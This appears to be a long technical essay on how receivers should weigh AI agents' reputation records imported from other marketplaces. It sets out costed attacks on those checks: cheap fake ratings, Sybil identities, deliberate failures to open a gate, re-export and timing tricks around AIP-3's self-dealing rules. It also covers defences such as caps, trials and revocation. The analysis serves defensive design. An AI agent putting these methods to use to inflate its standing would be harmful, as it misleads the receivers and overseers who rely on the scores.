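| Launderer | 24 easy tasks, no target tasks | Gets the target tasks |
| Whitewasher | A new identity with 8 easy tasks | Gets the target tasks |
| Sybil | 24 easy tasks split among up to six identities | Gets the target tasks |
| Sleeper | 24 easy tasks and some real target results | Doesn't get them |
| Learner | Easy tasks and a few deliberate failures at the target | Tested only against the gate described below |

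The sleeper fails because its poor results on target tasks have ten times the weight of its easy successes.

Three of the four defences tested left the launderer's advantage intact. Setting the weight by correlation doesn't help when the two skills are correlated among honest agents. Limiting the amount of borrowed reputation fails for the same reason as lowering β. A detector identified every launderer without false alarms, but detection doesn't reduce the advantage unless someone acts on the warning.

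The fourth defence was a gate, under which the platform borrows nothing for an agent until the agent has attempted a task of the target kind. This reduced the launderer's and the whitewasher's advantage to zero. The learner could get past the gate by failing one phone task on purpose, but it then needed 64 easy tasks to win the phone work. With two or more failures, it didn't succeed with up to 64 easy tasks. By the same formula, 128 easy tasks and two failures give the same estimate as 64 and one, so the gate makes the attack take more work but doesn't rule it out.

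A lucky success would be more useful to the attacker than a deliberate failure, because one success at the target task opens the gate and leaves the estimate at 1. An agent that succeeds a tenth of the time would need ten identities on average to get one success. A gate that requires several target tasks is much harder to pass by luck, but it also makes honest newcomers wait longer before their related experience counts.

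### Cap the evidence from elsewhere

The cancellation happens because Xia and Wang's formula has no starting estimate. An agent with no direct results is scored entirely on its borrowed results, however few there are. The code-review receiver starts with 6 imagined successes and 4 imagined failures, so one borrowed success at a weight of 0.1 moves its estimate from 0.600 to 0.604, and 24 move it to 0.68.

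That removes the one-task attack, but not an attack with many tasks. A spotless fake record of n tasks gives an estimate of

(6 + wn) / (10 + wn),

which reaches the 0.8 bar when wn = 10. At the median prices on ERC-8004, and if the receiver treats each top rating as a successful task, the attack costs very little:

| Evidence weight (w) | Fake records needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
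| 1 | 10 | $0.03 | $0.55 |
| 0.5 | 20 | $0.05 | $1.10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | $0.14 | $2.75 |
| 0.02 | 500 | $1.35 | $27.50 |

Lowering the weight mainly hurts honest agents. At w = 0.02, an attacker can still buy admission for less than the price of a cup of coffee, but the code-review agent's fifty real tasks count as only one task and leave its estimate at 0.63.

A cap limits the total instead. If the receiver never counts evidence from elsewhere as more than 5 local tasks, a perfect record gives at most

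(6 + 5) / (10 + 5) = 0.73.

At a weight of 0.2, the attacker reaches this maximum after 25 fake tasks, and further fake tasks add nothing. The receiver has to apply the cap to all outside evidence together, because with a separate cap of 5 for each issuer, two colluding issuers could bring the estimate to 0.8.

The right cap depends on the bar. To keep a perfect fake record below a bar of p, the cap must be less than

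(10p − 6) / (1 − p).

The limit is 10 for a bar of 0.8 but only 3.3 for a bar of 0.7, so a cap of 5 would let a fake record into an environment with the lower bar. With a bar of 0.9, the receiver could safely allow almost 30.

A cap also makes admission harder for honest agents. The code-review agent's 94% success rate counts as 4.7 successes and 0.3 failures under the cap, for an estimate of 0.71, so no record from elsewhere is enough to admit it. At a weight of 0.5 without a cap, its estimate would have been 0.84. The capped record still helps in the test of 20 past code changes, where the agent has to get 18 right instead of the 19 required without a record. If it really succeeds 94% of the time, this raises its chance of passing from about 66% to 88%.

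A fake record also lowers the requirement to 18. An agent that really succeeds 60% of the time then passes about once in 280 attempts, compared with once in 2,000 without the record. The receiver can accept that increase if it limits how often an operator may retake the test and the test is hard to obtain in advance.

A cap also has a statistical basis. If an agent succeeds 94% of the time in the old environment and 80% in the new one, Reznik's formula, described earlier, values its old record at no more than about six tasks, however long the record is. A cap near 5 is therefore reasonable for honest records from a moderately different environment, and is too strict only when the two environments are very similar.

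The cap should apply to failures as well, because fake criticism is as easy to produce as fake praise. Five counted failures lower a newcomer's estimate from 0.60 to 0.40, and the agent then needs 31 successes in a row to exceed the bar, compared with 11 for an agent with no record. Without a cap, fake failure reports could exclude the agent permanently. The receiver may have reason to count more failures from an issuer that checks its work carefully, but not from a registry where anyone can post.

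### Check payments and self-dealing

The cap limits what a fake record can achieve, while other defences make it harder to produce. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each piece of feedback cite a settled payment or a verified task. The citation alone isn't enough, because anyone can write a payment reference into a file. On Base, the study flagged 92.6% of the feedback that cited a payment, the same share as for feedback with no evidence.

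The receiver therefore has to look up the payment and confirm that it came from the reviewer, went to the agent and preceded the review. Even this check can reject honest agents. On Base, researchers traced 669 feedback records to payments using the x402 authorisation numbers cited in the records. In 668 cases, the money had gone into a single escrow account that many agents share. The escrow service later pays each agent at a different address from the one in its ERC-8004 entry. A receiver that accepts only payments to the registered address would reject almost all of these records, so it needs the escrow service's records to connect a payment with an agent.

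A real payment doesn't prove that the client was independent, either, because an operator can pay its own agent and get the money back. If the operator pays for fifty tasks at $6.65 each and the marketplace takes a 5% fee, it loses only about $17 of the $332.50. That is over a hundred times the $0.14 for fake reviews on Base, but still cheap if the new environment offers valuable work. Giving more weight to larger payments has the same weakness, because the operator gets those back too.

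When a receiver requires proof of payment, honest agents lose credit for unpaid and internal work, and their clients may also have to reveal whom they hired. Requiring this proof makes sense for open registries, where nothing else connects a review to a task, but less sense for a company's internal record of work that its own staff checked.

AIGEN Protocol addresses self-dealing directly in AIP-3. The draft's self-submission rule denies an agent credit in three situations:

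1. The same address created the task and submitted the work. Servers must enforce this.
2. The task's creator and the agent have attestations signed with the same operator key, and that operator signed at least half of the agent's submissions. Servers should enforce this if they can establish the link.
3. Two addresses with a shared operator key created the task and made the first submission within the same clock hour. Servers must enforce this when they can detect it.

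An operator can get around the first part by opening a second account. The other two depend on an operator key, which is optional and doesn't appear in the sample attestation. Under the draft, a server skips the second part if it can't tell whether two accounts are related. Even with a shared key, an operator can avoid the third part by creating a task at 10:59 and submitting the work at 11:01.

The rule has little effect on honest agents, since few need credit for tasks their own operator set. It would be stronger if a missing operator key led to less credit. Xiong and colleagues propose a similar rule for ERC-8004 that would extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account with the same source of funds. This would catch more second accounts, but funding sources can link accounts wrongly, so it could also stop unrelated customers of one exchange from rating each other's agents.

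### Make issuers answer for false records

Checks on clients don't help if the issuer itself is lying. AIP-3's discount doesn't help much either, because servers must publish their trust factors. A colluding issuer that wants its agent to start at 1420 on a server with a trust factor of 0.5 can certify a rating of 1840:

1000 + 840 × 0.5 = 1420.

The draft limits the gain from combined attestations to 600 points by default, so the agent can't start above 1600. However, that score may still be high enough for the most valuable tasks on the server.

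AIGEN Protocol relies on a list of trusted issuers. An issuer that certifies false records loses its place on the list, which the draft treats as equivalent to losing a deposit. That is true only if the issuer's future business is worth as much as the deposit would be. An established marketplace has a lot of business to lose, but one that someone set up last month to certify a single operator's agents has almost none, and its owner can start another.

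An issuer with a real stake deposits money in advance and forfeits it if someone proves a record false. If the issuer earns 10 units from selling a false record and gets caught a quarter of the time, the stake must exceed 40 units to make the sale unprofitable. The stake must also be large enough to compensate the receiver. Suppose an agent with a false record performs like an ordinary newcomer and costs the receiver 1 unit per task. If the receiver needs 30 tasks to notice, the stake must cover at least 30 units for each such agent. A single stake of 40 units behind ten false records is too small to deter the issuer or pay for the damage.

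Proving that an issuer lied is difficult. If an agent with a reported success rate of 94% succeeds only 60% of the time in the new environment, the issuer may have lied, or the work may be harder. An issuer that risks losing its stake whenever an agent performs poorly will stop certifying agents for environments unlike its own. Whether an issuer loses its stake should therefore depend on facts that an outsider can check, such as whether a task took place, who paid for it and what the agent delivered. Stakes still favour large issuers, because a small honest marketplace may not have the money to deposit.

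The receiver can find invented tasks by auditing a random sample. If half of an agent's 50 tasks were invented and the receiver asks for the work from five, the chance that all five are real is about 2.5%. Checking five tasks at half an hour each takes two and a half hours. If only five of the 50 were invented, the same sample would miss them all 58% of the time, but those five would inflate the record much less. The receiver should choose the sample itself after the issuer has signed the list, because otherwise the issuer can supply the five best examples. This audit won't expose work that was really done but for a client the operator controls.

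### Forbid re-export

Re-export can turn a record that the receiver would reject into one it accepts. Suppose the receiver gives marketplace A a trust factor of 0 and marketplace B a factor of 0.5, while B accepts A's ratings in full. An agent with a rating of 1420 at A starts at 1420 at B. If B then certifies that rating as its own, the agent starts with the receiver at

1000 + 420 × 0.5 = 1210.

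If the agent had come directly from A, it would have started at 1000. In this example, B only has to leave out where the rating came from, and nobody has to lie about the agent's work.

The new file also has a new date. An attestation from A that is 89 days old counts for almost nothing under AIP-3, but if B imports the rating while it is fresh, B can export it in a new file that is valid for another 90 days. Two cooperating servers could keep renewing an old rating by sending it back and forth.

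AIP-3's sample attestation has one field for the rating and no separate field for the part imported from elsewhere. An imported rating expires after the agent's third task on the new server, so a receiver can use the number of completed tasks as a clue and should be suspicious of a high rating based on fewer than three local tasks.

Under *KTP-Federation*, good conduct in one zone can raise an agent's reputation in partner zones. If each of those zones then exports the higher score, a receiver may count the same work more than once.

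The remedy is a rule that issuers certify only work they observed themselves. An environment may pass on someone else's attestation, but with the original signature, date and task details unchanged. The receiver can then decide how much to trust the original issuer. The rule is little burden to honest agents while the old marketplace is still running. If the marketplace closes, nobody can issue a new attestation, and a good record may expire through no fault of the agent. Signed receipts for individual tasks would preserve some of the evidence, if the receiver can still obtain the old marketplace's public key.

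### Why some Sybil attacks always work

These defences make laundering harder, but there is a proven limit to what a scoring rule can do alone. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, as Xia and Wang recount. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. For every such function, there is some situation in which an attacker gains by creating fake identities.

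An attacker could copy the entire network, creating a fake participant for every real one and having the fakes rate one another exactly as the real ones do. A symmetric rule must give the copy of the best agent the same score as the original, because their patterns of ratings are identical, and the attacker can then use that copy.

The result doesn't cover asymmetric rules, which treat some participants differently from the start. A receiver uses such a rule when it begins with its own test results or with a few issuers it has checked. An attacker who copies the network still can't copy the receiver's own observations. However, someone has to choose the starting points, and even honest agents are at a disadvantage if they have no connection to them.

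### Limit the total loss

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses trusted starting points to limit the money at risk, without trying to identify fake reviews. It measures trust in money, so if one agent extends $10 of trust to another, that link can support up to $10 of payments at a time. A client can pay an unfamiliar agent only if one or more paths of these links lead from the client to that agent and together have enough capacity for the payment.

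In the paper's example, honest agents have two links, each with a capacity of 10, into a group that an attacker controls. Payments from honest agents can't put more than 20 at risk at once, no matter how many identities the attacker creates or how much those identities claim to trust one another. A payment reserves capacity along its path until the client gives feedback. Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link from client to agent, worth the amount of the payment. Bad feedback destroys the reserved capacity. If the client doesn't respond in time, the system releases the capacity without adding a link.

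New agents can get their first capacity from a few trusted participants by paying a fee equal to that capacity. An attacker who pays $10 to put $10 at risk gains nothing from stealing that $10 once. Clients can also use up honest agents' capacity by giving bad feedback, but the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what they have paid to honest agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simpler policies, one that counted good reviews and another that added up the value of reviewed work. It didn't change under AgentValve. That follows from AgentValve's design, so the evaluation is more informative about the burden on honest users.

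The researchers built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 payments. For 44 of them, the network didn't have enough capacity by any route. The system approved 50 payments under the most generous limits reported for the number of paths and the links in each, and 41 under tighter limits. In a simulated network with 8,192 participants and many more links, it approved all the sampled payments under the generous limits. The system could therefore be practical in a mature market, but in a sparse one it would reject many honest agents along with the attackers.

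Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, or 0.6% to 3.2% of the code-review agent's $6.65 fee. That is acceptable for a review but too much for tasks that cost a few cents.

The limit caps the amount at risk at any one time, so total losses over the years can exceed it. An attacker can build up capacity through honest work and then cheat. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if clients don't notice a failure before the deadline, the system restores the capacity and the attacker can repeat the fraud. This is a serious weakness for code review, where a missed fault may not appear for months. AgentValve also counts only the payment, but a client who loses $6.65 on a bad review may lose far more from the fault the review missed.

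A receiver can apply the same principle to reputation by setting a budget for each issuer. For example, it could allow the old marketplace's agents a total of 100 tasks' worth of credit at a time. With a cap of 5 per agent, 20 agents could use their old records at once, and creating another thousand identities wouldn't increase the total. The receiver would release an agent's share after enough good local results and reduce the budget after bad ones. The budget would have to be small at first, so some honest agents would wait for credit or apply without their records. An attacker could also fill the budget with fake agents to keep honest ones out, so the receiver should reserve credit only for applicants that pass the test.

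## Admit on trial, update and withdraw trust

If the receiver counts outside evidence as at most 5 local tasks, the code-review agent's record adds 4.7 successes and 0.3 failures, which leaves its estimate at 0.71, below the 0.8 threshold. The receiver can still admit the agent on trial, giving it real tasks under tight limits until there are enough local results to decide.

The old record shortens that trial. After k successes in a row, the estimate is (10.7 + k) / (15 + k), which first exceeds 0.8 at the seventh success. An agent without a record needs eleven successes in a row. Each failure adds four successes to either requirement. An agent whose true success rate is 94% therefore needs about 10 tasks on average to pass with its record, and about 16 without it.

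A shorter trial is also easier to pass by luck. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and the receiver never ends the trial, its chance of ever passing is 0.8% without a record and 4.6% with one. Most of those lucky passes come early, so a limit of 30 tasks would prevent few of them, but it would stop the receiver from spending money on agents that are making no progress toward passing.

### What the record buys during the trial

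Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, with value caps for low-trust agents, but don't specify how large the caps should be. One way to set them is to use the bar. An agent with an estimated success rate of p is worth using as long as the loss from a failure is less than p / (1 − p) times the gain from a success. The table gives that limit at different points in the trial.

| Local results so far | Limit with the capped record | Limit without a record |
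|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 successes in 3 tasks | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 successes in 7 tasks | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 19 successes in 20 tasks | 5.6 | 5.0 |

When the agent arrives, its record entitles it to somewhat riskier work than other newcomers get. After 20 local tasks, the record makes little difference.

Supervision lets the agent do riskier work sooner. Suppose a person reads each review before anyone relies on it and catches 70% of the agent's failures, and a failure caught in time does no harm. With a gain of 1 for a success and a loss of 4 for an uncaught failure, the code-review agent averages a net gain of 0.37 per task, before subtracting the effort of checking, compared with a net loss of 0.43 unsupervised. An unknown newcomer under the same supervision averages a net gain of 0.12, so the agent's record justifies spending more effort on checking during its trial. The receiver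 should score the agent's review before the supervisor corrects it, so that the score reflects only the agent's work.

A value cap should limit the damage without making the work easier. Reviewing changes to an internal tool is a fair trial for reviewing payment code if the changes are equally complex, but correcting typos in comments isn't. The receiver should also raise the cap in steps, because an operator might behave well on small jobs so that it can cheat on the first large one.

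For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting an agent permissions only when a task needs them, with human approval where appropriate, and revoking them when the task ends. For routine, reversible work, an agent can have standing permissions, which it might earn with a high enough reputation score. An agent that reviews code could therefore have standing permission to comment, but would have to ask before each change to a file.

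The receiver also learns more from a trial than from a strict filter. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that always answered wrongly and compared ways of assigning work. They measured detection by F1, which is 1 when a system finds every bad agent and flags no good ones. Random assignment scored 1.00, and assignment in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. A filter that sent work only to agents with a high enough reputation, backed by enough evidence, scored 0.07, because low-rated agents got no more tasks and so produced no more evidence against them.

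### Let local results take over

AIGEN Protocol's AIP-3 draft replaces an imported rating with a local one after three completed tasks. Three tasks are too few to tell good agents from ordinary ones. An ordinary agent that succeeds 60% of the time passes all three 22% of the time, while a good one that succeeds 94% of the time fails at least one 17% of the time. If equal numbers of each arrive, about one in five agents that pass all three is ordinary.

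The switch can also penalise good work. In the beta model, three successes raise the code-review agent's estimate from 0.71 to 0.76. If the receiver then discards the old record, the estimate falls to 9/13, or 0.69.

AIP-3's sample record counts completed and failed tasks separately, so on a literal reading only completed tasks count towards the three. An agent that kept failing would then keep its imported rating until the file expired, so a server should count failed tasks too.

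The cap on outside evidence already limits how long a false record can help, as a quick switch would. After 35 local tasks, the imported record makes up a tenth of the total, and the receiver never has to choose when to drop it.

A long local record can make the receiver slow to detect that an agent has become less reliable. Suppose the agent has succeeded at 95 of 100 local tasks, for an estimate of 0.92, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 60% of the time. If the receiver doesn't learn of the switch, the estimate takes about 69 more tasks to fall below the bar, at an average loss of 1 unit each.

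The receiver can catch this sooner by checking the latest 20 tasks separately. Five or more failures should prompt a review. An agent whose success rate is still 94% has only about a 0.6% chance of failing that many, but one whose rate has dropped to 60% has a 95% chance.

The estimate at which an agent loses permission should be lower than the estimate it needs to gain it. With a single threshold, good agents would keep moving in and out of supervision, because even an agent with a 94% success rate has a 27% chance of failing at least once in its next five tasks. An agent that has just passed with seven straight successes has an estimate of 0.805, and a single failure lowers it to 0.77. If the receiver returns agents to supervision only below 0.75, this agent keeps its permission after one failure but loses it after two in a row. At an estimate of 0.77, the expected loss is about 0.15 per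 task, which is reasonable given the added stability.

### Rare, severe harm needs other evidence

A trial of ten tasks measures how often the agent does its job. It gives almost no evidence about whether the agent would leak a password or delete a database, because such failures might happen once in a thousand tasks.

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n if the event hasn't happened in n tasks. The limit is the rate p at which n tasks in a row without the event would have only a 5% chance, and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Fifty tasks without a leak rule out only leak rates above about 6%. The approximation is too rough for small samples, but solving the equation exactly gives a limit of 26% for ten clean tasks.

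Medical researchers use the rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it for samples larger than 30 and checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. A receiver that relies on complaints to find leaks has the same problem, since clients can't complain about a leak they never noticed.

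More tasks would help, but it is often easier to limit the harm an agent can do. Ignoring ordinary failures, if restricted tools and backups reduce the harm of a breach from 1,000 times the gain from a success to ten times, the tolerable breach rate rises from about 0.1% to 9%. Fifty tasks without a breach are then enough, provided each one gave the agent a chance to do harm and somebody would have noticed if it had.

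The receiver can also pool evidence across agents. If 200 agents running the same version have done 50 clean tasks each, their average breach rate is probably below 0.03%. That is useful evidence about the version, but it doesn't rule out careless instructions from a particular operator. For the most dangerous permissions, the receiver still needs planted tests and human approval.

### Pass on good and bad news

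Under *KTP-Federation*, what an agent does in one zone can change its score in partner zones. A gain counts at half strength and is then multiplied by the trust factor. In Perkins's example, an agent gains 5 points in a zone whose partner applies a factor of 0.8, so its score there rises by

5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.

Losses go back to zones the agent visited earlier. They count at 0.8 of their strength, and a recency factor reduces them further if the visit was long ago. An agent that loses 10 points soon after visiting a partner zone loses

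10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 5.76

there. News of either kind travels at most two steps and loses half its strength with each step. Changes passed on from elsewhere can't move a score by more than 10 points a day.

Perkins gives losses more weight so that bad agents can't escape their record by moving to a new environment. Reports of failures also need more help reaching new environments, because operators advertise only their agents' successes.

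But the same rule makes false accusations more damaging. Tomašev and colleagues describe reputation sabotage, in which a client gives a competitor's agent a valid task and then falsely reports that it failed. If a false report takes 5.76 points from an agent in the partner zone, the agent has to gain 14.4 points in the accusing zone to make up for the loss through good work there. Even an admission of error might not repair the damage, because if the accusing zone restores the 10 points as an ordinary gain, only 4 reach the partner and the agent stays 1.76 points down. A correction should therefore cancel the original entry in every zone that received it.

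The daily limit slows an attack but doesn't stop it. A compromised zone that reported a loss of about 17 points each day could cut an agent's score in a partner zone from 85 to zero within nine days. *KTP-Federation* requires a verified attestation for each report, but a compromised zone can sign those.

One defence is to lower an agent's reputation when it makes a false report. In the system tested in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is enough for its report to trigger an investigation. One false report lowers its reputation to 1/2, and by the same formula it then needs two confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. This works only if the reporter keeps its identity, because a new account would start at 2/3 again.

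The receiver can also limit the effect of each report. In Chard and colleagues' Cairn service, the worst possible rating lowers an unrated agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In their simulation, false ratings did almost no harm to honest agents while the raters who gave them were a minority, but as those raters approached half of the total, the system came to flag nearly all honest agents as bad.

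Partners would be safer sending each other an account of the incident, with the evidence, than a change in score. An unproven accusation is reason enough to supervise the agent more closely at once, but the receiver can wait for the evidence before counting the failure.

### Why newcomers have to start low

An agent with a bad enough record gains more by changing its name than by doing better work. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much everyone else loses when this is possible.

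In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs, and each player can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheaters get nothing, while a cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name, and after each round some players leave and new ones replace them. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round.

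If name changes are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape that punishment. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds to make a name change unprofitable. The average payoff is then about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

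Friedman and Resnick show that punishing newcomers only when someone cheated in the previous round, which might seem fairer, fails in a large group because somebody nearly always cheats or makes a mistake. They prove that when the group is large and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium produces substantially more cooperation than requiring dues from every newcomer.

Their result favours lower pay over smaller tasks as a form of dues. If a newcomer does full-sized reviews at a reduced fee, the clients gain what the newcomer gives up, whereas small tasks leave everyone with less. But the model assumes that everyone is equally able, so the only uncertainty is whether they will behave well. A receiver also has to find out whether a new agent can do the work, and small tasks make that cheaper to learn.

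Suppose an established reviewer earns $20 per task and a reviewer on trial earns $15. A good newcomer needs about 16 tasks to pass the trial, so it pays about $80 in dues through lower earnings. An operator that could make $200 by cheating once would still cheat and start again. The receiver could demand higher dues, but honest newcomers would have to pay them too.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) proposes financial penalties for markets where reputation alone isn't enough. If the receiver catches half of all cheating, and a caught cheater loses its deposit and pays $80 in new dues, the deposit must be more than $320 to make a $200 fraud unprofitable. Friedman and Resnick note that someone has to judge when to take a deposit, which isn't necessary with an entry fee. They also warn that a fee can exclude poorer participants and still be too low to deter rich ones.

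Choosing a starting rank for newcomers involves a trade-off. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calculates that if new accounts started at the median rank, about half of the honest participants would do better with a new identity. A lower starting rank tempts fewer people to switch but is harder on real beginners. The paper suggests three ways to handle entry: probation, earned entry, and vouching by members who are liable for the newcomer.

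Vouching lets some newcomers start with a higher score. In *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), a newcomer's first score depends on the reputations of the members who endorse it. This helps an agent that reputable members will endorse, but an honest newcomer with no endorsers still has to start at the bottom.

AIP-3's right to start under a fresh address protects operators' privacy, but it also lets them abandon bad records, and some of the resulting distrust falls on honest newcomers. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants without a record have abandoned a bad one and succeed 30% of the time, while the other 80 are honest newcomers who succeed 67.5% of the time. The average is again 60%, so the honest newcomers start 7.5 points lower than they would if the receiver could recognise the others.

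Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that prevents this while protecting privacy. An intermediary issues each person one certificate for each "arena", such as a single marketplace. It signs the certificate without seeing the pseudonym on it, so even it can't connect the pseudonym with the person. Under AIP-3, a server couldn't require such a certificate if the certificate revealed the agent's identity elsewhere, but it could offer a shorter trial to agents that choose to show one. The certificate should go to the operator, since an operator can easily copy an agent. Operators with several companies might still get several certificates.

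A wider arena makes bad records harder to escape and gives receivers more evidence, but it also reveals more about each operator. Because portable reputation encourages wider arenas, a receiver should ask only for links between the identities whose records it intends to count.

An imported record can discourage whitewashing because it gives the agent something to lose. The receiver should note which record an agent used and never let that record shorten a second trial under another name.

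### Expiry, revocation and severance

An AIP-3 attestation can last up to 90 days, and the import procedure does not check whether the issuer has withdrawn it. An agent that commits a serious breach the day after getting its attestation could keep using it for another 89 days. The receiver can avoid this by asking the issuer for the agent's current status before granting any new permission, although the issuer then learns where the agent is applying.

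Scores also go out of date between checks. Cairn halves the weight of a rating every three days. A receiver's saved score doesn't reflect this decay until someone posts a new rating, and then the score jumps. Chard and colleagues recommend rereading the score before acting on it.

Forgetting old evidence helps bad agents as well as good ones. In Cairn's simulation, agents that had turned bad received little work once the system detected them. As the evidence against them faded, they came back into use and failed again before the system caught them. A receiver that has withdrawn permission because of serious misconduct should not restore it until the agent passes a new test, however old the evidence gets.

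Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's active permissions, and those it has passed on to other agents, if its reputation drops sharply or its behaviour looks suspicious. A false accusation could also trigger them, so the first step should be a suspension that a person can quickly reverse.

*KTP-Federation* has a similar measure for whole environments. A partner must report incidents within 24 hours under the sample contract, and either side can normally end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In an emergency, such as an active breach or a compromised signing service, a zone can block all traffic from its partner at once. The zone also stops work in progress and isolates the partner's agents, and the agreement stays suspended during the investigation.

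Stopping a payment or a database change halfway might do damage, unlike stopping a code review. Each type of task therefore needs its own rule for whether the agent should finish, undo its work or stop at once.

The receiver also doesn't have to treat all of the partner's agents alike. If the old marketplace turns out to have signed false records, the receiver can remove the imported evidence and keep its own. The score of an agent with 28 successes in 30 local tasks then falls only from 0.86 to 0.85, so the agent can keep working. An agent with seven successes in eight local tasks falls from 0.77 to 0.72 and returns to supervision. If attackers have taken over the agents themselves, all of them must stop, regardless of their past results.

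### Correct mistakes quickly

Perkins allows 30 days for the two zones in a dispute to negotiate, 30 more for mediation and 60 for binding arbitration. A dispute can therefore last 120 days, long enough for an agent that reviews a code change every ten minutes to do over 17,000 reviews. It can also outlast an AIP-3 attestation.

The parties to these disputes are zones, so an operator has to persuade one of them to take up its case. The zone that issued the record may have little reason to challenge it.

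American credit-reporting law gives people a more direct route. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a person can dispute an entry directly with the agency that holds their file. The agency must:

- investigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends relevant new information during that time;
- notify whoever supplied the entry within five business days;
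- correct or delete the entry if it is wrong or incomplete or if nobody can verify it;
- send the person the result within five business days of finishing.

The agency can dismiss a frivolous complaint but must give its reasons. If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the person can add a short statement to the file, and the agency must mark the entry as disputed in later reports. After a deletion, the person can have the agency notify anyone they name who received the entry in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. The agency can restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate.

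The law covers files on people, not software agents, but its rule on notifying past recipients is the one that matters most for portable reputation. Without that rule, a receiver may keep using a falsely reported failure after the issuer has deleted it. The rule on unverifiable entries needs more care, because an operator could dispute every failure in the hope that some clients won't reply. The receiver should therefore apply the same standard to successes that nobody can verify.

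Thirty days is still slow for an agent. Software can check signatures, timestamps and payments within minutes, and a person could make a provisional decision within a day or two. The longer timetable makes sense for arguments about contracts and compensation. In the meantime, the receiver can check whether the disputed entry would change how it treats the agent. An agent that passed its trial with seven straight successes and then failed once has an estimate of 0.77. A second, disputed failure would lower it to 0.74, below the 0.75 limit, so the agent should work under supervision until someone rules on the dispute.

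Disputes should also cost something to start. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the agent put down a deposit before the task and that a client who challenges the result put down the same amount. A panel then decides who loses their deposit. If someone finds an error after the deadline for disputes, as can easily happen in code review, the agent's reputation still changes.

### Signs that the policy is failing

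A receiver can follow all these rules and still have the wrong cap, weight or bar. The table lists signs that one of them is wrong and the records needed to detect those signs.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with old records do worse than forecast | The receiver gives the records too much credit | Forecast on arrival and every local result |
| Agents with records do no better than those without | The records don't predict local work | The old record, its issuer and the credit given |
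| Failures rise just after a cap goes up | Agents behave differently when more is at stake | Permissions and task values, with dates |
| New accounts appear soon after revocations | Whitewashing | Revocations, arrivals and any links between accounts |
| Many appeals succeed | False accusations or poor grading | Accuser, evidence, decision and time taken |
| Almost nobody reports a failure | Failures go unnoticed | Who checked each task, how, and faults found later |

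Some differences between forecast and actual success rates will be due to chance. Suppose 20 agents arrive with capped records like the code-review agent's, and the receiver forecasts a 71% success rate for them. If each agent does ten tasks and they succeed at 60% of the 200, the gap is 11 points with a standard error of about 4. That is large enough to justify lowering the cap while the receiver looks for the cause. With only five agents, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

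The receiver should also check how its software scores an agent with no history. In an early version of the system in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, an error in filling in missing values put an inactive newcomer at the 89th percentile, above a strong, established researcher at the 75th.

The log should preserve each attestation as it arrived, along with the rule the receiver applied and any later correction. Cairn keeps every rating in a log that users can add to but not rewrite, and replaying the log reproduces the scores exactly. A receiver with a similar log could replay it to see which past applicants would have passed with a cap of 3 or 10.

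Replaying the log can't show how the agents the receiver refused would have performed. To learn that, the receiver can choose one in ten arrivals at random, ignore their old records, and give them the same trial as any newcomer. It can also give a few low-risk, supervised tasks to applicants it would normally refuse. If the agents whose records it ignored do as well as those records predicted, the records are useful. If the applicants it would normally refuse do as well as those it admitted, the receiver is turning away good agents.
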